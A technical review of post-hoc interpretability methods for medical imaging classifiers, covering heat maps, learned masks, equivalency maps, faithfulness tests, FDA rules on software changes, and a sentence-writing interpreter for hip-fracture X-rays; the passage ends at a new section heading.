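# Post-hoc interpretability of deep learning in medical imaging: explaining a trained network without retraining it

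## The trained classifier, the interpreter and what stays unchanged

Post-hoc interpretability methods explain a machine-learning model after its training has finished. In medical imaging the model is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose adjustable numbers (the weights) a computer has tuned on labelled scans. Such a network can estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, but it gives no reasons for its estimate. A post-hoc method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a second procedure that turns the network's internal numbers, or its pattern of outputs, into something a radiologist can read: a coloured map over the image, a sentence, a list of findings or an altered version of the scan.

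These networks are already in clinical use. Mesko (2026) reports in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, with more in radiology than in any other field. Reyes, Meier and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* that a person could in theory follow every computation inside such a network, so the common label "black box" is slightly misleading. However, the computations are not in terms that mean anything to a clinician.

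### From an X-ray to a diagnosis

A classifier that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, might take as its input, x, a chest X-ray scaled down to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 brightness values. The first layer slides small filters across this grid. Each filter multiplies the pixels under it by its weights and adds up the products, and a commonly used rule then sets any negative sum to zero. One filter may give large numbers along edges, and another in bright patches. The next layer applies its own filters to the first layer's output, and so on through dozens of layers. A layer's outputs are called its activations.

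In DenseNet-121, a network design common in chest X-ray research, the last of these layers produces 1,024 small grids. Each grid is averaged to one number, and the resulting 1,024 numbers are the network's representation of the X-ray. The encoder, h, is the part of the network that computes this representation, h(x).

What remains is the head, g, and it is short. It multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers by a weight and adds up the products and a constant:

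g(h(x)) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄(x) + b

The result is the logit s, a raw score that can take any value. The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1, so a logit of 1.4 becomes about 0.80. If the manufacturer has set the threshold at 0.5, the product reports cardiomegaly. The whole classifier is f(x) = g(h(x)). A classifier for fourteen diseases has fourteen sets of head weights and outputs fourteen logits.

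Anyone with the weights can list the head's 1,024 products and find that, say, number 317 added 0.6 to the score, but nobody knows what number 317 measures. It might track the width of the heart, pacemaker wires, or a blend of the two with something that has no name. The split between h and g can also come at an earlier layer. h(x) is then larger and closer to the pixels, and g includes all the layers that follow.

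### What an interpreter does, and two ways to judge it

An interpreter maps h(x) to terms that a clinician knows, though some interpreters bypass h(x) and work from the behaviour of f. They change the image, record how the score moves and report which changes mattered. Many interpreters also use gradients, which measure how fast the logit changes with a single pixel or activation. Reyes and colleagues separate local explanations, which concern one patient's image, from global ones, which describe what drives a classifier's predictions across a whole population. A radiologist reading an image mostly needs local explanations, while global ones suit a developer checking the classifier before release.

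An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the classifier reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. It can have either property without the other. Suppose the cardiomegaly classifier relies on a mark that one hospital's portable scanner prints in the corner of the image, because the sickest patients have their X-rays taken in bed. If an interpreter outputs "enlarged cardiac silhouette", its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting the corner would be faithful, but a radiologist might well dismiss the interpreter as broken.

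*A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of chest X-rays in which the letters marking the patient's right and left sides drove the prediction. The researchers discovered this from activation maps, a type of heat map. The maps were useful because they showed something no radiologist would have given as a reason.

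A post-hoc method may produce a faithful explanation, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which covers AI for microscope slides, notes that the explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary training optimises only prediction, so it creates no set of readable variables on which the prediction depends. The paper is about text models, but the argument also applies to images. It also raises the Rashomon problem: many different networks can fit the same data about equally well, so even a faithful explanation of one of them may be arbitrary. This matters most to someone who hopes to learn about the disease from the network, and less to someone auditing the one network that a hospital has bought.

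### Three arrangements that all go by "without retraining"

Papers use the phrase "without retraining" for set-ups that differ in what they leave alone, and so in which model they explain.

In the simplest set-up, the interpreter explains the classifier f itself without changing it. The deployed decision is still f(x), so a hospital could delete the interpreter without changing any patient's result. Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) built one such interpreter, SSplain, for a given classifier of retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the blood vessels in the eyes of babies born early. SSplain scores each pixel of a retinal photograph and forces the scores to be sparse and smooth to preserve the image's structure. Sunger and colleagues report that it beats common explainers on smoothness and on a measure of accuracy. The smoothness result supports only the explanation's plausibility,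 since smoothness is a property of the picture rather than the network.

A different set-up freezes the encoder, keeping its weights fixed, and replaces the head, so the decision comes from f′(x) = g′(h(x)). Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, do this with networks trained on everyday images. They replace the last linear layer with a classifier based on k-means, a method that sorts data into clusters around typical examples. They report no loss of performance from this change, but a slight loss when they also use earlier layers to produce concept-based explanations.

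Here the explanation describes f′, which can be wrong about different patients than f even if the two are equally accurate. If each errs on 100 of 1,000 X-rays in a yes-or-no task, they may disagree on as many as 200. A hospital that still runs f could therefore get an explanation from f′ for the opposite of f's diagnosis. Judging whether f′ can stand in for f requires knowing how often they agree case by case, which their accuracies alone do not show.

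*TTE-CAM* (2026) is a borderline case between explaining a trained network and replacing it. It converts a trained image network, without retraining, into one whose final prediction depends only on a set of maps, which serve as the explanation. If the converted network returned the same logit as the original for every image, its maps would explain the original too. The paper makes the weaker claim that the conversion preserves predictive performance on two medical imaging tasks. It also goes too far in calling ordinary post-hoc maps inherently unfaithful because they do not drive the output. A map can describe a network accurately without driving its output, though somebody has to check that it does.

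The remaining set-up brings in a generator, a separate network that has learned to draw medical images. The generator alters the patient's scan bit by bit and a program feeds each version to the classifier, until the diagnosis changes. Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, describe several systems of this kind. Some use an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder D that redraws the image from the code. (E is the generator's own and has nothing to do with h.)

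The explained model is again f, and its weights and deployed decision stay unchanged. But the explanation covers f only on images that the generator can draw. It usually starts from the redrawn scan D(E(x)), which f may score differently from the real scan. Salahuddin and colleagues list limited resolution among the weaknesses of these methods. If redrawing blurs away the fine lines of an early lung disease, no alteration will reveal that f depends on those lines.

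### Reasons for leaving a classifier alone

The most concrete reason is regulatory. In the United States, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device. Some decision-support software, on which the FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, falls outside device regulation. One condition for that exclusion, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, is that the software does not process or analyse a medical image. Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

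The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), still listed as final in June 2026, sets the test for later changes to the software. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, needs a new 510(k), and the manufacturer may not sell the changed version until the agency clears it. Under the guidance, a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new submission even when the performance claims stay the same. Retraining a classifier so that it explains itself can change every weight in it, so a manufacturer would probably struggle to argue that the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer must also verify and validate changes that need no submission.

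The FDA does not forbid retraining, however, and this argument is weaker now that a manufacturer can file a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, the tests it will run and the risks. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), changes that follow an authorised plan need no further submission. Healthcare Dive relays the agency's example of an intensive-care alarm that its maker retrains on more data to reduce false alarms. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the same document, officials said that plans are optional and that a change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary test. A plan therefore helps a manufacturer that foresaw, when it filed, that it would want a more interpretable version, but it does little for a product already on sale without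 a plan.

Adding an interpreter may also need review, even if the classifier is frozen. The 2017 guidance describes a hypothetical manufacturer that adds a calculated quantity to the display of a monitor of the brain's electrical activity. The FDA says this change requires a new 510(k), because an error in the new quantity could lead a physician to misdiagnose a patient. A generated sentence next to a cardiomegaly score also adds information and a new source of error. The guidance does not discuss explanations, but the analogy looks close.

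The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices mentions heat maps among the displays that a user can switch on and off. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to describe these displays and how they might affect users' decisions. The draft is not yet final, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027. A developer who runs an interpreter only as an in-house audit adds nothing to the product, so the request probably does not apply.

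Retraining can also be impractical. It takes computing time and, above all, the original training images, which a hospital that bought the classifier will rarely have and which privacy rules may keep it from getting. Training an interpretable version often requires extra labels too. Salahuddin and colleagues describe a model that grades knee osteoarthritis by first predicting ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then computing the grade from them. Experts had to label the training images with those concepts.

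That osteoarthritis model was built to be interpretable from the start, which is the main alternative to post-hoc explanation. Another such model is ProtoPNet, which compares patches of an image with typical patches learned in training and bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the similarities. Both models compute their scores from quantities a person can read, whereas a post-hoc interpreter is not part of the computation it explains. For this reason, some researchers object to any use of post-hoc explanation in medicine. However, Salahuddin and colleagues cite work showing that even in models built to be interpretable, the predicted concepts can carry information beyond what their names suggest, so the label "bone spurs" may stand for more than bone spurs.

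The last reason people give is accuracy, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a fundamental trade-off between predictive performance and transparency, but the results Salahuddin and colleagues collected do not show a consistent trade-off. They report that ProtoPNet is interpretable without losing performance, and that a descendant of it reached the best results of its time on fourteen diseases in a public chest X-ray dataset. However, a model that predicts the malignancy of lung nodules from named attributes only approached the performance of its opaque three-dimensional competitors. They add that prototype networks are harder to train. A manufacturer might reasonably fear that a retrained product will be less accurate, but this loss is not inevitable and can be measured.

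### Access to the classifier's internals

Every interpreter needs some access to the classifier, and most need a lot. An interpreter that reads h(x) needs the activations, and one that uses gradients needs the weights to run the network backwards from the logit. Reyes and colleagues call these white-box methods. They consider black-box methods, which need only inputs and outputs, much easier to integrate where internal access is limited, as in commercial products. Many such products give the hospital only a score or a flag.

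Generator systems with the same goal can need different access to the classifier f. Among those that Salahuddin and colleagues describe, one by Cohen and colleagues changes the image's code in the direction of the gradient of f, so it needs access to the inside of the classifier. Another, by Schutte and colleagues, needs only the classifier's outputs. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's labels from the code, then moves the code along the direction the regression found. Because this direction comes from a stand-in for f, someone still has to check that f's own score changes as expected.

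Queries can partly replace gradients. Estimating the effect of each pixel in a 224 by 224 image by changing one pixel at a time takes 50,177 queries for one patient, including one for the unaltered image. Covering squares of 16 by 16 pixels reduces this to 197 queries but gives a much coarser result. If the product returns only a yes or a no, most of those 197 answers will be identical and carry almost no information about which squares mattered. A hospital team could instead explain an openly available classifier for the same disease, but that explanation would not apply to the commercial product.

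## Heat maps and learned masks

The most common post-hoc explanation is a heat map, or saliency map, which is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the classifier's score. There are many ways to compute one, and in one common case the map accounts for the score exactly.

### When the map adds up to the score

Take the cardiomegaly classifier again. Each of its 1,024 final grids has 7 by 7 cells, so there are 49 locations. Write A_k(u,v) for the activation in grid k at location (u,v). Averaging the grids and applying the head's weights involve only multiplication and addition, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. The head could just as well score every location first and average the 49 scores afterwards:

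M(u,v) = w₁A₁(u,v) + w₂A₂(u,v) + … + w₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄(u,v)

s = b + (1/49) × (sum of M over all 49 locations)

The grid M is the class activation map, or CAM. If the logit s is 1.4 and the constant b is −0.6, the 49 location scores in M add up to 98 and average 2.0. This average and b together account for the whole logit. Boubekki and Clemmensen prove the identity in one line and conclude that networks that end this way already have the structure of a self-explaining model.

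However, the sum is exact only for cells of the last grid, not for pixels of the X-ray. Each of these cells is computed from a large part of the image, so the score of the cell over the left lung base can depend on the edge of the heart or a letter in the corner. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a classifier that avoids this mixing by scoring patches of the X-ray separately. On ten findings, its AUROC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one) was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. This is encouraging for anyone building a new classifier, but the method can't explain one that a hospital already runs.

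### Grad-CAM, and what is lost when the head is not linear

Many networks do not end in an average and a single linear layer. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) extends the idea to them by using gradients in place of the head's weights. It runs the image through the network and keeps the grids A_k from a late layer. It then runs the network backwards to get the gradient of the logit for each activation, and averages those gradients over the H × W locations of each grid to get one weight per grid:

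α_k = (1/HW) × (sum over all locations of ∂s/∂A_k(u,v))

The map is the weighted sum of the grids with negative values set to zero:

L(u,v) = max(0, α₁A₁(u,v) + α₂A₂(u,v) + …)

Software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

With average pooling and a linear head, the gradient is w_k/(HW) at every location, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM divided by HW, with negative values set to zero. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked this on eight X-rays and found that the two maps agreed to within 0.00002, against a peak value of about 31. Even with this architecture, removing the negative values hides the evidence against a class. The total of 98 might consist of 150 points for cardiomegaly and 52 against, but the Grad-CAM map shows only the 150.

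The sum generally doesn't match the logit when the rest of the network is nonlinear or treats locations differently. Suppose a head computes s = A(1) − A(2), with activations of 3 and 1. The logit is 2, but the gradients of +1 and −1 average to zero, so the map is blank. Gradients also measure only the slope at the current image. If a later layer has levelled off, the slope can be near zero for the activations that produced the score. Integrated Gradients, also a common method, addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. Its pixel values sum to the difference between the two images' logits, but they depend on the choice of reference.

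Grad-CAM can localise poorly on vision transformers. These networks cut the image into patches, let every patch exchange information with every other, and usually base the decision on a separate summary vector rather than an average over locations. Chapagai and colleagues trained a transformer and a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and measured how densely each Grad-CAM map covered the chest compared with an even spread over the whole image. For findings that the network reported, the median ratio was 1.55 to 1.67 for DenseNet-121 but only 0.98 to 1.21 for the transformer, which is close to no localisation. LIME and SHAP, which do not use Grad-CAM's formula, agreed fairly well with each other on the transformer but hardly at all with Grad-CAM, so the poor localisation probably comes from Grad-CAM.

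### Masks fitted to a single image

Another approach is to search for a small part of the image that is enough on its own for the diagnosis. *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) does this with a U-Net, a type of network that outputs an image the same size as its input. The method trains a small U-Net from scratch for each image, which takes a few seconds, and keeps the classifier f frozen. The U-Net outputs a mask m with values near 0 or 1, and multiplying the image x by the mask gives the explanation e, in which everything outside the mask is black. Training minimises a weighted sum of seven penalties. In the table, y is the classifier's original diagnosis and r is a random background.

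| Penalty | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Σ_ℓ α_ℓ d(φ_ℓ(x), φ_ℓ(e)) | the same activations φ_ℓ in each layer ℓ |
| Output matching | KL divergence from f(x) to f(e) | the same probabilities for all classes |
| Label | −log p(y given e) | the same diagnosis |
| Area | sum of the values of m | few pixels |
| Binarisation | sum of the values of \|m − m²\| | values of exactly 0 or 1 |
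| Total variation | sum of differences between neighbouring values of m | smooth, connected regions |
| Robustness | −log p(y given m·x + (1 − m)·r) | the same diagnosis on a random background |

Suhail and colleagues applied Med-CAM to four classifiers, for breast tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal photographs and brain MRI. For the tissue slides, they weighted the matching, compactness and robustness penalties in the ratio 10:100:10. The tissue classifier's average confidence rose from 85% on the original images to 96% on the masked ones, and the skin lesion classifier's rose from 75% to 93%.

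Suhail and colleagues present these rises as an improvement, but the rises also show that the masked image did not reproduce the classifier's behaviour. If it had, the confidence would have stayed at 85%, which is the aim of the output-matching penalty. Either the removed pixels held evidence against the diagnosis, or the black surroundings themselves pushed the score up. In both cases, those pixels were relevant to the classifier. The mask shows a set of pixels that is sufficient for the diagnosis, which is useful, but there may be other sufficient sets, and none of them shows how the classifier weighed the whole image. They also say the masks are guaranteed to preserve the diagnosis. A weighted sum of penalties cannot guarantee that, though anyone can check it by running the classifier once on the masked image.

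The Med-CAM paper compares its method with Grad-CAM only by eye and notes that Med-CAM's outlines are much sharper. The penalties favor sharp outlines, so the sharpness is not evidence about the classifier. Neither is the size of the region, which depends on how the penalties are weighted. In an earlier paper on everyday photographs, *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025), the same group varied the weights and got masks covering anything from a small patch of a dog to the whole animal. Some of the masks in that paper still look informative. When the network mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paintbrush, the mask covered the decorative print on the seat.

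### Equivalency maps

Sengupta and Anastasio (2023), in *A Test Statistic Estimation-based Approach for Establishing Self-interpretable CNN-based Binary Classifiers*, try to recover the additive property of the CAM at full resolution. A two-way classifier computes one number, the test statistic t, and compares it with a threshold. For a linear classifier, t is a sum over pixels of weight times brightness, so one can display the products as an image. For a deep network, they freeze the encoder and train a decoder that turns its activations into an image T, the equivalency map, whose pixels should add up to t. The training loss is the squared difference between t and that sum.

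The new network matched the original's accuracy on simulated mammograms (77.8% for both) and retinal scans (99.1%), and nearly matched it on chest X-rays with and without cardiomegaly (83.0% against 83.3%). Because the decoder learns to reproduce the score for each image, these results are better evidence that the two networks agree than equal accuracy alone would be.

The location of the evidence is less certain. Infinitely many images have the same sum, and a decoder that put the entire score into the top left pixel would have the same training loss. The decoder's architecture presumably keeps the bright pixels near the lesion, because it passes along grids from earlier layers at matching positions. Sengupta and Anastasio acknowledge that no theory guarantees this. They retrained the decoder from different random starting points and got similar maps, with similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.98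 out of 1, so the result is at least repeatable. They also state that the method offers a substitute for the original classifier rather than an interpretation of it, which makes it a case of the frozen encoder with a new head, f′.

### Does the map depend on the network at all?

The most basic test of a heat map is to break the classifier and see whether the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained on everyday photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map with random weights as with trained ones. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods together. In a second experiment, they trained networks on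 shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the object. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had become random, so an analyst judging by eye could easily have accepted the maps, even though the signs of their pixel values no longer matched the original.

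Arun, Gaw and colleagues repeated the test on chest X-rays with eight methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). Five failed on pneumothorax (air around the lung) and two on pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, contrary to the earlier result. A likely reason, given in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), is that the outcome depends on the images as well as the method. On tasks built to control for this, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed.

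The test is therefore informative mainly when a method fails it. A CAM passes almost automatically, because random head weights almost always give a different weighted sum. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the head in 2026, the average correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the transformer. Both networks passed, even though the transformer's maps were nearly uniform.

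### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Most evaluations compare the map with an outline a radiologist drew around the disease. One measure is the hit rate, the share of images in which the hottest point of the map falls inside the outline. Another is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

The early results were poor. Arun and colleagues scored how well each map ranked diseased pixels above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. On pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a U-Net trained on outlines scored 0.404. A single mask, made by averaging the outlines in the training and validation images and used for every patient, scored 0.142 and did as well as most of the methods. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods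 with a separate group of three radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its IoU was on average 27% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% below. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes. The classifier recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with a high AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

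Recent benchmarks show little progress. Chapagai and colleagues, using the radiologist data of Saporta and colleagues, measured a Grad-CAM hit rate of 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. A review for radiologists, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), cites hit rates between 0.30 and 0.41 for three map methods on mammograms. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports better results for Grad-CAM on lung scans, with a hit rate of 0.91 and a mean IoU of 0.72. Scores vary this much partly because diseases, networks and ways of drawing the outline differ.

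Some of a heat map's score also comes from highlighting the places where disease usually appears. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew a box around the hot region of each map, then moved the box without resizing it, either by shifting it, placing it at random or centring it in the image. A map passed the test for a finding only if its original box did better than the best of the moved boxes. Even when a 10% overlap counted as success, CAM and Grad-CAM passed for only two to four of seven findings in ChestX-ray14. Qiu also ran the test on radiologists in a second collection, where they passed for four to seven of seven or eight findings and the two map methods passed for two or three.

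Qiu left cardiomegaly out of the count because the heart is in nearly the same place in every frontal X-ray, so a fixed box always succeeded on it. This weakens the main localisation result for equivalency maps, which comes from cardiomegaly alone. Sengupta and Anastasio report that on average 89% of the brightest 1% of pixels in an equivalency map overlapped the radiologist's box, compared with 84% for Integrated Gradients and 12% for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM figure also looks oddly low, because Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121, tested on X-rays from the same NIH collection, put its Grad-CAM peak inside the box in 96% of cardiomegaly cases. The measures differ, but the gap is so large that the 12% probably reflects the particular network or implementation more than Grad-CAM in general.

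### Why agreement with a radiologist is not faithfulness

An overlap score compares a map with a radiologist's outline. The calculation does not use the classifier, so the score cannot show whether the map accurately reflects how the classifier works. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes this point about the hit rate and the share of a map that lies inside the lesion. It gives the example of a public brain tumour dataset in which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. A classifier trained on those images may well use those parts, and a faithful map would then score badly.

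Qiu's experiments show that a map can locate findings well without reflecting what the classifier used. He used a separate network, trained without diagnoses, to compare each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays, and marked the patches that looked unusual. The resulting map did not depend on the classifier, yet it located 50% of findings, averaged over eight diseases, against 48% for CAM and 53% for Grad-CAM. Multiplying it by a map of the classifier's own evidence raised the figure to 60%, because the combined map included information that the classifier did not use. But when Qiu covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's score changed, the combined map was the least faithful of the three.

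A low overlap score is just as hard to interpret. Saporta and colleagues point out that it can arise when the method correctly shows a classifier relying on the wrong region, or when it misrepresents a classifier that works properly. People tend to explain low scores away. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* calls its Grad-CAM maps compelling evidence that the network had learned real disease patterns, then reports a mean IoU of 0.08 with the experts' outlines.

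Testing faithfulness requires altering the image. In a deletion test, the researcher removes the hottest pixels first and records how quickly the classifier's score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that filling the gaps with a fixed value, such as grey, can distort the result. The classifier never saw grey squares in training, so the squares may cause part of the fall that would otherwise be attributed to the missing tissue. Med-CAM's black surroundings raise the same problem, and its robustness penalty only partly addresses it.

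*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether heat maps beat displaced boxes, matched radiologists' outlines, and marked patches whose removal changed the output, with 256 runs of the model per image. The maps of ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three tests. Every medical vision-language model in the study, a kind of model trained on images paired with text, failed at least one. A heat map can therefore give real information about what a conventional classifier depends on, but each classifier needs to be tested. Such testing is rare. According to the 2026 review for radiologists, 179 radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021 used explanations, and only one of them formally measured their quality.

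### Is location enough of an explanation?

A map that passes every test accurately shows where the evidence lies. Its value depends on the assumption that a reader who knows the location can work out the rest. That assumption is reasonable for a single nodule in a clear lung, but often it is not.

A clinician would like to tell from a heat map whether the diagnosis is right. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps concentrated on the chest went with correct findings, using 303,768 decisions per network from hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. For DenseNet-121 at the NIH, where its training images came from, the concentration separated right from wrong findings no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is chance). The distance of the logit from the decision threshold did better, at 0.646. At the Vietnamese hospitals the concentration was somewhat informative, at 0.618, but in the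 opposite direction from the slight tendency at the NIH. An error detector that combined concentration with confidence, using weights learned at the NIH, therefore got worse in Vietnam. Across all sites and both networks, the results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the map to such a detector. This is probably because a confident false alarm for pneumonia also rests on something in the lungs, so its map looks like the map of a true case. Sengupta and Anastasio saw the same resemblance in their equivalency maps.

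A reader also cannot tell from the map what the classifier detected. The 2026 review notes that some pneumothorax classifiers have relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. A drain can run through the same part of the chest as the trapped air, so a warm patch there could reflect either one. Radiologists judge cardiomegaly by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest. A warm patch over the heart is consistent with that comparison, but also with a response to pacemaker wires.

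Normal images are the hardest to explain, and they make up most of the images in screening. An X-ray gets a low logit for pneumonia because no location scored highly, and the absence of pneumonia has no specific location to highlight. Grad-CAM discards negative scores, which leaves a blank or faint map, and software that stretches every map to the full colour range will turn the faintest traces red. Sengupta and Anastasio found no specific pattern in the equivalency maps of normal images. For a healthy brain scan, Med-CAM selected the brain's outer boundary and central tissue, which are present in almost any such scan, with or without a tumour elsewhere.

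## Interpreters that write sentences

A heat map can mark a broken hip, but it cannot describe how far the broken ends have moved apart or whether the bone is in several pieces. A sentence can, and radiologists also use sentences to report to other doctors. *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2018) describes an interpreter that writes one sentence about each X-ray. It is far simpler than the language models that later groups have used, so it is easy to see what such an interpreter learns.

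### A sentence writer for a hip-fracture classifier

Gale and colleagues started with a DenseNet they had already trained to detect hip fractures on pelvic X-rays. They describe its performance, an AUROC of 0.994, as equivalent to a human radiologist's. They froze this classifier and trained a second network to turn its activations into text.

Of the 50,363 X-rays, 4,010 showed a fracture, and each fracture came with a description from the original radiology report. These descriptions varied too much in wording and content for a network to learn them well, so a radiologist labelled every fracture again for how far the bone had moved (displacement), whether it was in several pieces (comminution) and whether one part had driven into another (impaction). This took less than three hours, or under 2.7 seconds per fracture, because describing a known fracture is much easier than finding one. A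 program then combined these labels with the recorded location into sentences such as "There is a mildly displaced, comminuted fracture of the subcapital neck of femur". X-rays without a fracture all got the same sentence, "No fracture was identified on this study". The sentences used 26 different words in total.

The interpreter reads the DenseNet's last activation map before averaging. The map divides the X-ray into 8 by 8 regions and holds 412 numbers for each. Two stacked LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which each carry a memory of 512 numbers from word to word, produce the sentence one word at a time:

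1. An attention step gives each of the 64 regions a weight between 0 and 1, based on the activations and the second LSTM's memory, and multiplies the region's numbers by it.
2. The first LSTM updates its memory from the weighted regions, and the second updates its own from the first.
3. An output layer combines the second LSTM's memory, the previous word and the weighted regions into a probability for each word in the vocabulary.

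For a sentence of L words, training minimises this loss:

ℓ = −(1/L) × (sum of log p_t over all L words)

Here p_t is the probability the interpreter assigns to the correct word at position t. The DenseNet's weights stay fixed, so it does not learn from the sentences to distinguish mild displacement from severe.

### How the sentences scored

On the 348 fractures in the test set, the interpreter scored 77.97 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many words, and runs of up to four words, a generated sentence shares with a reference sentence. The same network scored 25.67 when trained and tested on the original report text. The gap is mostly because the standardised sentences are easier to predict, and Gale and colleagues call the result unsurprising. Nine words are the same in every fracture sentence, so even an interpreter that ignored the X-ray would get many of the words right.

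The radiologist who had made the labels read the generated sentences and the original reports for 200 test fractures and judged whether each appropriately described the fracture's location and character (displacement, comminution and impaction).

| | Appropriate location | Appropriate character |
|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences | 90% | 98% |
| Original radiology reports | 99% | 78% |

The interpreter's most common location error was naming the neighbouring part of the bone, such as "transcervical" for a subcapital fracture. The most common fault in the reports was leaving out the fracture's character. The template always includes it, so part of the 20-point advantage comes from the format.

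Gale and colleagues asked five doctors to rate explanations of 30 fractures from 1 to 10, and to assume that the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source. The mean score was 4.4 for heat maps alone, 7.0 for sentences alone and 8.8 for both together. These ratings measure how satisfying the doctors found the explanations, which is a form of plausibility. All 30 X-rays showed real fractures, so the doctors had no false alarms to detect. They might have rated a correct sentence just as highly if it came from a radiologist who had never seen the classifier's output.

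### Describing the fracture and explaining the diagnosis

The loss compares the sentence only with a radiologist's labels and doesn't use the classifier's logit. The interpreter therefore learns to describe the fracture, but training doesn't reward it for explaining why the classifier gave its answer.

Suppose a hospital trains such an interpreter for each of two frozen classifiers, using the same training sentences. One classifier detects the break in the bone, while the other relies partly on which scanner took the image. If both classifiers' representations contain enough information about the fracture, the interpreters will write the same sentence for the same patient, and a reader could not tell the classifiers apart.

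These interpreters may also fail to explain a classifier's mistakes. When a classifier wrongly reports a fracture in a healthy hip, a well-trained interpreter should write that there is no fracture, because it learned to write that for healthy hips. This would be a useful second opinion, but it would not explain the false alarm. Gale and colleagues evaluated the sentences only on X-rays with fractures, so their results do not show how often this happens.

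They accept part of this criticism. They write that a human explanation is often post-hoc and may not reflect how the person reached the decision, but that doctors expect such explanations and are satisfied with them. The comparison is reasonable, except that the diagnosis and explanation here come from two networks with different training targets, rather than from one person as they do with a radiologist.

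Gale and colleagues also hypothesize that the DenseNet learned the features needed for the descriptions while learning to detect fractures. The 98% result supports this, since it shows that another model can predict displacement from the DenseNet's frozen representation. However, the experiment does not test whether displacement influenced the diagnosis.

The arithmetic of the head shows how the first claim can be true and the second false. If one of the DenseNet's 412 grid averages tracks breaks in the bone's outline and has a weight of 2, while another tracks displacement and has a weight of 0, the interpreter can read both, but of the two, the diagnosis depends only on the first average. More generally, if the score is a single weighted sum, the 412 averages can change in 411 independent directions without changing the score. The averaging also discards each region's position, which the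 interpreter can still use to name the location. Displacement probably affects the real classifier's score, since a badly displaced fracture is easier to see, but the sentences do not show how much.

### Language models that receive only the classifier's outputs

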